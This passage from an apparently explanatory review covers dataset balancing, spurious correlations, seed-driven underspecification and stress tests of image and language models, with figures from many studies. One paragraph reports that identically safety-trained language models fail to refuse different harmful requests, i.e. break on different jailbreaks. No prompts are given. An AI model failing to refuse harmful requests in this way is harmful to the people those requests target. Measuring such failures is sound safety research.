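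A rule based on colour alone would be right about 92.5% of the time on this data, and the trained network reached 93.7%. With colours assigned independently of the digits, the network's accuracy fell to 71.7%. On the worst combination of digit size and colour, it was 38%.

Training on jointly balanced data raised overall accuracy on the independent colours to 88.0% and worst-group accuracy to 0.84. The network also seemed to stop representing the colour. A simple classifier could predict the colour from the unbalanced network's internal activity with 99.6% accuracy, but its accuracy on the balanced network's activity was only 48.6%, about chance.

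A short calculation explains the success. Let c be the core features and r the rest of the input. In this graph c depends only on the answer y, and r depends only on the attribute z, so the balanced distribution is

Q(c, r, y, z) = P(y) · P(z) · P(c | y) · P(r | z)

Summing over z and applying Bayes' rule gives

Q(y | c, r) = P(y) · P(c | y) / Σ P(y′) · P(c | y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The rest of the input, r, has dropped out. The best prediction uses only the strokes, and nothing on the right-hand side changes when the correlation between digit size and colour does.

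The calculation needs two conditions. Among cases with the same answer, the core features must be independent of the attribute. Among cases with the same attribute, the rest of the input must be independent of both the answer and the core features. Schrouff and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for the best model on balanced data to be risk-invariant and optimal, but not that they are necessary. The result carries over to a real network only if the network comes close to that best model, which balancing can't guarantee.

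### Where the features cause the answer

In other tasks the input comes first. Readers see a product review and then decide whether it was helpful, so the text causes the rating:

wording → rating ← U → Z → suffix

Schrouff and colleagues marked each of a set of Amazon reviews according to Z, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". They then trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether readers had rated a review helpful. With equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews, worst-group accuracy was 0.09. Joint balancing raised it to 0.40.

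The jointly balanced model scored 57.4% on its own training distribution and 58.3% when the suffix had no link to the rating. Schrouff and colleagues count it as risk-invariant because these scores are close, although their general conditions do not hold for this graph. The rating is a collider, so the wording and the suffix are no longer independent among reviews with the same rating.

They also conclude that the jointly balanced model is not optimal, since the class-balanced model scored 65.8% on its own training distribution. This is weak evidence, because part of that score could have come from the suffixes. Without the link, the class-balanced model scored 55.8%, slightly below the jointly balanced model. Their regularization experiments, described below, are stronger evidence.

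### A second factor that nobody measured

The third graph adds another attribute, V, which shares unobserved causes with both the answer and Z. In the digit images, V determined whether a green cross appeared at the top left or top right. V was 0 for 20% of the small digits and 90% of the large ones. Schrouff and colleagues balanced digit size against colour, as before, and ignored the cross.

The network's accuracy was 76.9% on the balanced data but 64.7% when neither colour nor cross was linked to digit size, and its worst-group accuracy was 56%. In the calculation above, r now includes the cross, which does not drop out because it still depends on the answer. Counting the digits by size and colour would not have revealed the problem. A hospital could make the same mistake by balancing its chest X-rays by sex and diagnosis while chest drains still predict the diagnosis.

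### Entangled features

In the fourth graph, the answer and the attribute both affect the same feature. The noise was blue if the digit was large or if Z was 1, and red otherwise. A balanced set of 400 images has 100 for each combination of digit size and Z. Of these, 300 are blue, and 200 of the blue images show large digits. All 100 red images show small digits. So the colour still predicts the answer, even though digit size and Z are independent.

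The network scored 90.3% on data like this. Schrouff and colleagues then tested it on images where the colour depended on Z alone, so that some large digits were red. Overall accuracy was 67.2%, and worst-group accuracy was 0%, as expected if the network had learned to treat red as proof of a small digit.

This test changes both the correlation between digit size and Z and the way the colour arises, which the family of distributions defined above holds fixed. Large red digits would never appear within that family, so the failure would probably be milder. The results for the green cross and the entangled colour also do not include a model trained on unbalanced data, so they show how much error remained after balancing but not whether balancing helped.

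*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, 2021) had already proposed a remedy for entanglement. The method starts from a distribution in which the answer and the attribute are independent, then looks for a representation of the input that keeps them independent even when the representation's value is known. Colour in the digit example fails this requirement because, among the blue images, every small digit has Z = 1 but only half of the large ones do.

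### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

It is tempting to think of balancing as erasing the unwanted path between the answer and the attribute and leaving the rest of the graph alone. For the coloured digits that is correct. For the reviews it is not, and a small example shows why. Suppose half of 400 reviews are detailed and half are brief, and half of each kind carry a marker because they come from a page where readers vote generously. The table gives the number rated helpful:

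| | With marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Brief | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Before balancing, detail and the marker are independent, since half of the reviews are detailed whether or not they carry the marker. Joint balancing gives a weight of 2/3 to helpful reviews with the marker and unhelpful ones without it, and a weight of 2 to all other reviews. This makes the rating and the marker independent, but it also creates a correlation between detail and the marker, because detailed reviews now make up a third of the weighted reviews with the marker and two thirds of those without it.

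Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. After they balanced the data, a statistical test detected no link between the answer and the attribute (p = 0.34) but a clear link between the core feature and the attribute (p < 0.0001).

The new correlation matters when developers combine balancing with regularization, which here means adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's outputs differ between values of the attribute. On the original 400 reviews, a model that uses only detail incurs no penalty, because detail is equally common with and without the marker. On the balanced reviews, the same model does incur a penalty, so training pushes it to ignore detail, the feature it should use.

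The Amazon experiment followed this pattern. With a medium or strong penalty, models trained on the original reviews performed about equally well regardless of how strong the correlation was in the test data. For models trained on balanced reviews, medium penalties made performance less stable, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths.

Combining the weights with a penalty can help for other graphs. A milder penalty, which compares outputs only among cases with the same answer, markedly improved worst-group accuracy for the entangled colour. With the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the model relied on the cross alone. Makar and colleagues show that the weights and penalty work well together on a graph like the one for the coloured digits. In their analysis, the weights correct the bias that the penalty alone would produce, and the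 penalty makes the weighted estimates less noisy.

### Knowing the graph

The theory is most useful to someone who already knows the causal graph, and few developers do. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the graphs of real systems as "often misspecified or incomplete". Even the direction of an arrow can be unclear. A disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, just as digit size causes the strokes. But if the label comes from a radiologist's report, the image causes the label, just as a review causes its label. The two graphs require different treatment, and it may be impossible to tell from the data alone which is right.

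Schrouff and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's failures to their cause. When balancing a dataset of celebrity photographs still left a gap between groups, they tried pre-training and then regularization, and concluded that there was probably another confounder, which they could not identify.

They avoid this difficulty in their digit and review experiments by building the graphs themselves. They added the colours, crosses and suffixes, so they knew which features were spurious and could remove the correlation at will. Such semi-synthetic data can show that balancing fails under a given graph, but not how often real data have that graph or whether real features divide neatly into core, background and entangled parts.

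In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used data that were also semi-synthetic to test what happens when developers balance on the wrong attribute. In one set of chest X-rays, a pacemaker predicted fluid around the lungs, and the link was stronger in one sex than in the other. Models relied on the pacemaker, which produced a gap between the sexes. Sex and diagnosis were already independent, so there was no correlation between them for balancing to remove.

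They repeated this design with digits, faces and online comments. In one set of results, averaged over two reweighting methods, accuracy for the worse-off group (the worse-off sex, in the X-ray version) was 0.705 with no correction and 0.699 after balancing group against answer. Balancing the shortcut attribute against the answer raised accuracy to 0.779, and balancing all three variables raised it to 0.792. A gap between two groups is therefore not enough reason to balance them.

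A second paper by the same team, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), offers a measurement that needs no causal graph. It compares how a pre-trained network represents two groups internally, among cases with the same correct answer. The team proves that if these representations are nearly identical, changing the groups' shares in the fine-tuning data can have only a slight effect on each group's accuracy, apart from any change in overall accuracy. For two large X-ray models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points. The method can help a hospital decide which data to collect.

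### When the correlation is real

Joint balancing also assumes that the model should not use the link between answer and attribute. If a disease is more common in one group, the weights remove true information. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this case 3,000 times with the same weighting formula. In one condition, 20% of patients belonged to a minority with a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else.

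A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases before weighting and 36.8% after, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from the minority's higher miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a standard audit could have recorded a gain in fairness with almost no loss of accuracy.

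The small group suffers most because the weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, and the overall rate lies close to that of the majority. In log-odds, the shift for group g is

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | g)

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]. For the minority the shift was −0.26. When the group with the higher rate was the majority instead, it was only −0.07.

The simulations used accurate labels. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors had under-diagnosed a group, its recorded rate would be too low, and the same weights might correct part of the error. Telling which case applies requires knowing how the labels were produced, which is again a question about causes.

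### Whether exact balance is necessary

Some researchers have recently questioned whether equal groups should be the target. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a simple classifier would perform after training on each of 117,649 mixtures of four subgroups. Full balance gave an average subgroup accuracy of 0.921, but the best tenth of the mixtures all reached at least 0.918, and some of those were far from balanced. In a test on artificial bird photographs, oversampling the rare groups to exact balance left worst-group accuracy at 0.37, about where it started, while a different target mixture raised it to 0.54. The calculation assumes bell-shaped feature distributions and two known attributes.

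Joint balancing still does well when its assumptions roughly hold. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text from several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals where drug abuse is more common in one hospital's notes. A model can learn to recognise each hospital's style and use it to guess whether a note involves drug abuse. They compared training methods while varying how much the link between source and answer changed at test time, and found that removing the link from the training data remained a strong baseline. Every method had the advantage of a recorded source for each text. Tan and colleagues note that if the confounder is unrecorded and nothing in the data stands in for it, identifying the shift is mathematically intractable.

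## Controlled experiments: balanced training sets and repeated training runs

The digit and review experiments in the previous section used features that the researchers had added themselves. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead balanced collections of ordinary photographs, in which many features correlate with gender and nobody has a full list of them. They trained networks on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same collection and compared what the networks had learned. Because the researchers control the training set, such an experiment can show that a change in the data caused a change in the model, but only for the collections and networks they tested, which are mostly small by current standards.

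### Gender leakage after balancing

Photographs in COCO are labeled with the objects they contain, and those in imSitu with what the person is doing. In both collections, the labels correlate with gender. In COCO, for example, a photograph that includes a plate is more likely to show a woman than a man. The networks had to name the objects or the activity, but never the person's gender.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the labels reveal about gender by training a separate network, the attacker, to predict a person's gender from the correct labels alone. The attacker's accuracy on held-out photographs is the dataset leakage. Its data contained equal numbers of men and women, so 50% is chance. Model leakage is the accuracy of another attacker that predicts gender from the model's outputs instead of the correct labels.

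Comparing these two numbers directly would be unfair to the labels, because a model makes mistakes and mistakes blur the information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model, and measured the leakage again. Amplification is the difference

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where a is the model's accuracy, λ_M(a) is the model leakage and λ_D(a) is the leakage from labels with random errors. If Δ is above zero, the model's outputs reveal more about gender than the task and some random mistakes would explain. The accuracy measure here is F1, which combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model reports.

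They then removed photographs until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage (%) | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Leakage from labels with random errors (%) | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
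| Model leakage (%) | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 (%) | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' outputs still revealed it, and amplification was about as large as before. Balancing reduced model leakage by seven points on COCO and by just two on imSitu. Amplification on COCO stayed level only because leakage from the labels containing errors fell by about as much as model leakage.

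Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled features that correlate with gender. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and, across all scenes, appear more often with women. A network that raises its "cooking" score whenever it detects a child will give women higher cooking scores than men. Researchers could not balance how often children appear with men and women, because the children were not labelled. The green cross in the digit experiments caused the same problem.

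Two further results fit this explanation, though neither identifies the features responsible. When the researchers covered every person in COCO with a black box, amplification fell only to 5.29 points, so roughly half of it seems to have come from the surroundings, or perhaps from the size and shape of the boxes. They also trained a network to do its task while preventing a second network from predicting gender from its internal activity. On the original, unbalanced data, this reduced amplification to 4.57 points on COCO and 6.63 on imSitu, and F1 fell by only one to two points.

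Balancing also shrank the training sets, by 73% for COCO and 40% for imSitu, and the models became less accurate. Training on an unbalanced set of the same reduced size would have separated the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data. A milder version of the COCO data, in which no object appeared more than twice as often with one gender as with the other, provides some of this evidence. It kept 15,473 photographs, and the model trained on it had an F1 of 51.95% and amplification of 9.73 points, so the loss of data is not the main reason amplification persisted.

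The attackers had the model's raw scores but only yes/no values for the correct labels. Raw scores contain more detail, which may account for some of the measured amplification. Leakage also differs from an error rate, because a model can give women slightly higher cooking scores without getting a single photograph wrong. These results therefore show that the scores still depended on gender after balancing, but they don't show that this dependence did harm.

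### Groups that a network finds harder

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on photographs of 9,177 celebrities. The networks were less accurate for women than for men, even though 56% of the celebrities were women.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, offer an explanation that needs neither a shortage of data nor a spurious correlation: a network may simply find one group harder than another. They call the resulting gap in accuracy difficulty disparity, and they measure it in two ways. Let A and B be groups of equal size:

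estimated disparity = accuracy on A after training on A alone − accuracy on B after training on B alone

observed disparity = accuracy on A − accuracy on B, after training on both together

The amplification factor k is the observed disparity divided by the estimated disparity. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' Δ, which concerns information about gender. Suppose a network reaches 95% on A when trained only on A, and 85% on B when trained only on B. With k = 1.2, the 10-point gap would grow to 12 points when one network is trained on both.

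Bell and Sagun expect k to exceed 1 because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained in the usual way to prefer simple patterns and learn them before complex ones. In joint training, the network first learns the patterns that suit the easy group, which limits what it can learn for the hard group.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories, using the dataset's coarser grouping of those categories. They found pairs of categories that a network separates easily, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and pairs that it often confuses, such as carnivores and medium-sized mammals. They then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one two-way task. For example, flowers and medium-sized mammals might share the answer 0, and aquatic mammals and carnivores the answer 1. Each pair served as a "group", and the two groups were the same size.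 Group membership was unrelated to the answer.

The network eventually classified every training example in both groups correctly, though it took longer on the hard group. An auditor who looked at the final training accuracy would therefore have seen no gap between the groups. On test images, the gap stayed larger than expected from training on each group separately.

Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a common image network, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. The ResNet-18 result is only suggestive because its margin is wide. LeNet's result is not a reason to prefer it, because the simpler networks had low accuracy overall and may have performed equally badly for all groups. For ResNet-18, k peaked early in training and then settled a little above 1, so developers who stop training early, as many do to prevent memorisation, may widen the gap. Wider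 versions of the network had a k close to 1.

Joint training used twice as many images as separate training, yet average accuracy was lower, which means that the combined task was harder. Interference between the two tasks could therefore have widened the gap even without a preference for simple patterns.

Bell and Sagun also looked for the effect in photographs of people and homes. They cut down FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by perceived age and race, so that every racial group had the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages. They then trained ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age bands. The network did worst on faces labelled black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than they had predicted from training on each group separately. For faces labelled white, the gaps were smaller than predicted.

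Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from families across a wide range of incomes. With equal numbers of photographs from each income quarter, gaps between the poorest quarter and the others were again larger than predicted. This evidence is weaker because the quarters differed in which objects they showed and the network used features learned from another collection. Even in FairFace, lighting or image quality might vary between groups in ways nobody recorded, so hidden features of the kind Wang and colleagues describe could contribute to the gaps.

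Bell and Sagun found that a simple measure of the CIFAR-100 data, the distance between the average images of two categories, explained about 6% of the variation in how well networks told the categories apart. The order of difficulty also changed from one type of network to another. Better measures may exist, but these results suggest that an auditor can better identify which group will be hard by training and testing the model than by inspecting the data alone.

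For the faces labelled black, the best remedy was to add photographs until that group was about 1.6 times as large as the others. This narrowed its gap with every other group. Showing the existing photographs twice as often also helped, but less.

### Where balancing by group works

None of this makes balancing a bad idea. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with more elaborate methods on four standard benchmarks, each with a known spurious correlation:

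- CelebA asks whether a celebrity is blond. In the training photographs, 24% of the women are and 2% of the men.
- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a land or a water species. Its makers pasted most birds onto a matching background.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" go with contradiction.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. Mentions of a sex, race, religion or sexual orientation go with toxicity.

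A group is a combination of answer and attribute, such as blond men. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from the small groups more often. Group DRO, the main alternative, shifts weight throughout training towards the groups with the highest current loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

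| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

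Both ways of balancing groups beat standard training on all four benchmarks. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 photographs, so subsampling keeps only 224 of 4,795, less than 5%, yet it does best on that benchmark. The network had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection, which must have helped. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, cutting all groups to the same size can lower worst-group error when extreme feature values are fairly common.

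Balancing barely improved results on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because negations hinting at the label occur in only a small part of the data, so discarding enough examples to remove this mild correlation completely does more harm than good.

The benefit also depends on attribute labels, which matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. For every method, the researchers chose the training settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 for group subsampling. Subsampling was still more accurate, at about 68% against 58%, but its drop was larger than the original advantage of balancing.

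Reweighting can stop working when a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero whatever the weights are, and the weights have little further effect on training. Developers prevent this by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained with little of either, group reweighting lost 12 points and group subsampling lost 1.5. A network that has memorised its training set can therefore fall short of the best model for the weighted data, which is the model that the theory of balancing describes.

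Developers who have no attribute labels can still balance the classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) did this on CelebA and CivilComments by showing the network the smaller class more often. After long training, worst-group accuracy fell to the level reached without balancing, probably because the network had seen the few examples of some groups, such as blond men, so many times that it memorised them. Stopping training early, at the right time, seemed to prevent this.

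Discarding examples from the larger class (subsampling) avoided that problem, but in Waterbirds it also shrank a group that was already small. The larger class there is land birds, which includes the few land birds pictured over water. In CelebA the rare group belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling helped. LaBonte and colleagues therefore correct Idrissi and colleagues, who had advised against subsampling classes as a general rule. The right choice depends on which class contains the rare group, and someone without attribute labels may not know that.

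LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. They found that larger models generally did better on the worst group, provided the classes were balanced in a way that suited the data. Without that balancing, larger models did no better or did worse. These results revise an earlier finding that wider networks did worse on the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA.

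### Many attributes and larger models

All four benchmarks have one labelled attribute that matters. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced a harder test built from handwritten digits. In the training images, seven other properties, including the background colour, the texture and the shapes beside the digit, were each paired with the correct answer 70% of the time. In the test images, these properties were unrelated to the correct answer.

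Giving more weight to small groups raised the average accuracy across groups from 80.3% to 87.4% on CelebA, but lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 30.1% on the new digits. In the digit runs, the method had labels for only one of the seven properties at a time, so the model could still use the other six as shortcuts. Labelling more properties did not make the method work. Seven properties with ten values each have ten million combinations, nearly all of them empty in any data set of this kind, so the problem of empty cells returns. Results were similar for questions about everyday photographs, though they come from a single training run. Accuracy there was 43.3% with two groups and 24.2% with 133,328 groups, compared with 44.8% for standard training.

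The networks barely used one of the seven properties, the digit's position in the image. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that this type of network could not easily represent position. When they added layers that supply the coordinates, the networks used position too. The shortcuts a model learns therefore depend on both its architecture and its data.

Reducing the gap between groups on one attribute can also widen it on another. Cherepanova and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with a penalty on the difference in average loss between men and women. The average gap in AUC between the sexes fell from 0.047 to 0.028 on test images, but gaps between age groups widened, an example of what Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering. But the test set had only 234 images. On a validation set of about 45,000, the gap between the sexes without the penalty was 0.007, so much of the test-set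 gap and its reduction may have been due to sampling error.

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing at a much larger scale. CLIP is a type of model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They trained over 150 versions of it, training each on a billion image-text pairs, and studied two biases. Representation bias is a tendency to favour "man" over "woman", or the reverse, for images that give no evidence either way. Association bias is a link between gender and occupation.

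Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. It removed only about 10% of the examples, so the doubt that shrinking the data raises about the COCO result does not apply here. The researchers also tested whether unlabelled features that correlate with gender cause bias. They reasoned that a model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They therefore labelled a set of such features, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced those as well. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse than it was with plain balancing, probably because the method could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

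Using balanced data for only the last tenth of training was enough to change representation bias substantially, whereas association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. Fine-tuning an existing model on a small balanced set is therefore more likely to reduce representation bias than association bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but does not guarantee fair behaviour in use. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, though balancing brought a clearer improvement in CLIP than on COCO and imSitu.

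### Identical training, different models

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed determines the network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples, and developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

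A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. With the chest X-rays discussed earlier, for example, the random seed may determine whether a hospital gets a model that detects the collapsed lung or one that detects the drain.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which the spurious feature raises the held-out score above what the proper evidence alone allows. Every well-trained model will then use the feature, so repeated runs will share the defect. Comparing several training runs therefore helps to tell the two apart. Fixing a structural failure requires giving up some held-out accuracy or changing the data. With underspecification, one of the runs may already have produced a better model with the same score, which a suitable test can identify.

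"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images could therefore differ by five points on pixelated ones, and ordinary accuracy gave little indication of which would do better.

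Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while the seed moved the result by only a few points around that low average. Most of the failure was therefore common to all 50 copies, and underspecification explains only why some failed worse than others.

The choice of seed mattered more in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the grammar determines the answer but a model might guess from the profession instead, for example by assuming that "she" is the nurse. The correlation between a model's gender leanings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it was almost unrelated to accuracy. A model could do well without relying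 on the stereotype, but nothing in the standard procedure steered training away from it.

Evidence from two medical systems supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-disease model varied in accuracy within each skin type, but chance could explain most of this variation. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

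Repeated training runs can underestimate how much models that fit the data equally well differ on unusual cases. Changing the random seed produces only some of these models, so a small spread between runs does not prove that the training data determine how a model handles such cases. All the runs may have learned the same shortcut because it was the easiest to learn, as would be expected from simplicity bias.

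### Predictive multiplicity

For the person affected, it matters whether another training run would have led to a different decision. D'Amour and colleagues connect their findings to work by Marx and colleagues on predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person.

In the earlier loan example, 50 applicants in group a would repay. The model approves 40 of them and refuses 10. A second training run with a different seed could produce a model that also approves 40 but refuses a different 10. The seed would then determine the decision for 20 of the 50 applicants, or 40%. If the same happens among the other applicants, the two models have identical accuracy, selection rates and error rates in every group, so they score the same on every group fairness metric.

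Two models that each get a share e of cases wrong can disagree on at most 2e of them, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Pairs of identically trained ResNet-50 copies, with an error rate of about 24% on ImageNet, disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images. Copies of a larger type of model, with an error rate of 14%, disagreed on 6%. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, disagreement rose to 51% for the ResNet-50 copies and 25% for the larger models. Part of the rise is expected, because models that make more mistakes can disagree on more cases.

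*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examines how random seeds affect fine-tuned language models. It introduces a measure of how consistently models with different seeds answer each test item, and reports significant variability in both this measure and overall scores on standard language benchmarks. Developers who publish only an average over seeds leave out the models' disagreement on individual items.

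### Repeated runs of newer language models

Few researchers can afford to train a large model several times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare even for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons easier for others by releasing 45 new pretraining runs, with nine seeds at each of five model sizes. The largest model has 410 million parameters, not many more than the BERT models of 2020.

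The most direct recent test supports D'Amour and colleagues at a somewhat larger scale. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models of a billion parameters the same safety training and recorded how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models had different pretraining seeds but the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. The choice of data had more influence on how often a model failed overall. An audit of the data might therefore give some information about a model's failure rate but little about which inputs cause the failures.

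The later training stage had a small effect in that experiment, but it can have a larger effect on other measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a case in which changing only the fine-tuning seed moved a one-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Both findings can be true because a seed can change the overall failure rate without much changing which inputs are most likely to cause failure.

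*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. The models first grew more alike, then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again late in training. If the trend continues, the seed may matter less in very large models than it did in BERT. But the models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, so as models grow, disagreement may disappear last where examples are scarce. None of these studies repeated the pretraining of a model as large as today's leading commercial systems, so how much the seed matters in those systems is unknown.

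## Stress tests: trained models given unusual inputs

In a stress test, a tester changes the input to a finished model in a way that leaves the correct answer known, then checks whether the model still gives that answer. D'Amour and colleagues ran one by showing pixelated photographs to 50 copies of the same network. Stress tests need only black-box access, so outsiders can run them on commercial systems. Testers can also build rare feature configurations on purpose.

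### Familiar objects in strange poses

Most photographs of a school bus show it upright, at a moderate distance. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how Inception-v3, a Google network that classified 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, classifies objects in other poses. They used computer-generated images of 30 traffic-related objects, such as a fire truck and a traffic light.

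The network was right 83% of the time when the images showed the objects from ordinary viewpoints, so the use of artificial images did not by itself explain its errors. When the researchers then chose each object's position and rotation at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. Changing the lighting made little difference. Turning an object by eight to ten degrees was sometimes enough to make the network misclassify it.

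More than 99% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other networks trained on ImageNet, and 75.5% fooled an object detector trained on a different set of images. Extra training on strange poses of the 30 objects did not help much with new objects of the same kinds. For example, a network trained on images of one upside-down fire truck still had trouble recognizing another.

The failure rate of about 97% probably exaggerates the gap between the network and a person, because the random poses included objects so far from the camera, or so close to it, that people might not recognise them either.

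That rate also does not predict how often the network would fail in use, because a stress test does not measure how common the tested conditions are. A 97% failure rate on strange poses adds about one error per 1,000 images if those poses make up one in 1,000 of a camera's images, and nearly 50 if they make up one in 20. Any stress test can show that a failure exists, but someone has to observe the system in use to learn how common it is.

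### Natural photographs that fool a network

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues looked for unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if either version classified it correctly in any of ten croppings or gave the correct answer a probability above 15%. From the rest, they chose 7,500 clear pictures by hand to form the dataset ImageNet-A.

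DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images in ImageNet-A, classified about 2% of them correctly. Networks from the same period usually scored at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 kinds of object. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, estimates that people would classify about 90% of its images correctly.

Many of the errors looked like shortcuts. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They classified different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

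The 2% results from how the researchers selected the photographs. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter removed 89% of these because the network had at least some success with them, and the researchers kept 80 of the remaining 8,925. ImageNet-A shows that different networks can fail on the same clear, natural photographs, but it does not show that such photographs are common.

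This weakness has shrunk a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten times as much labelled training data raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while better network designs looked more promising. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP, trained on captioned images from the internet, classified 77% of ImageNet-A correctly. The 2018 results on strange poses are equally old and are not a reliable description of current models.

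### Adversarial examples

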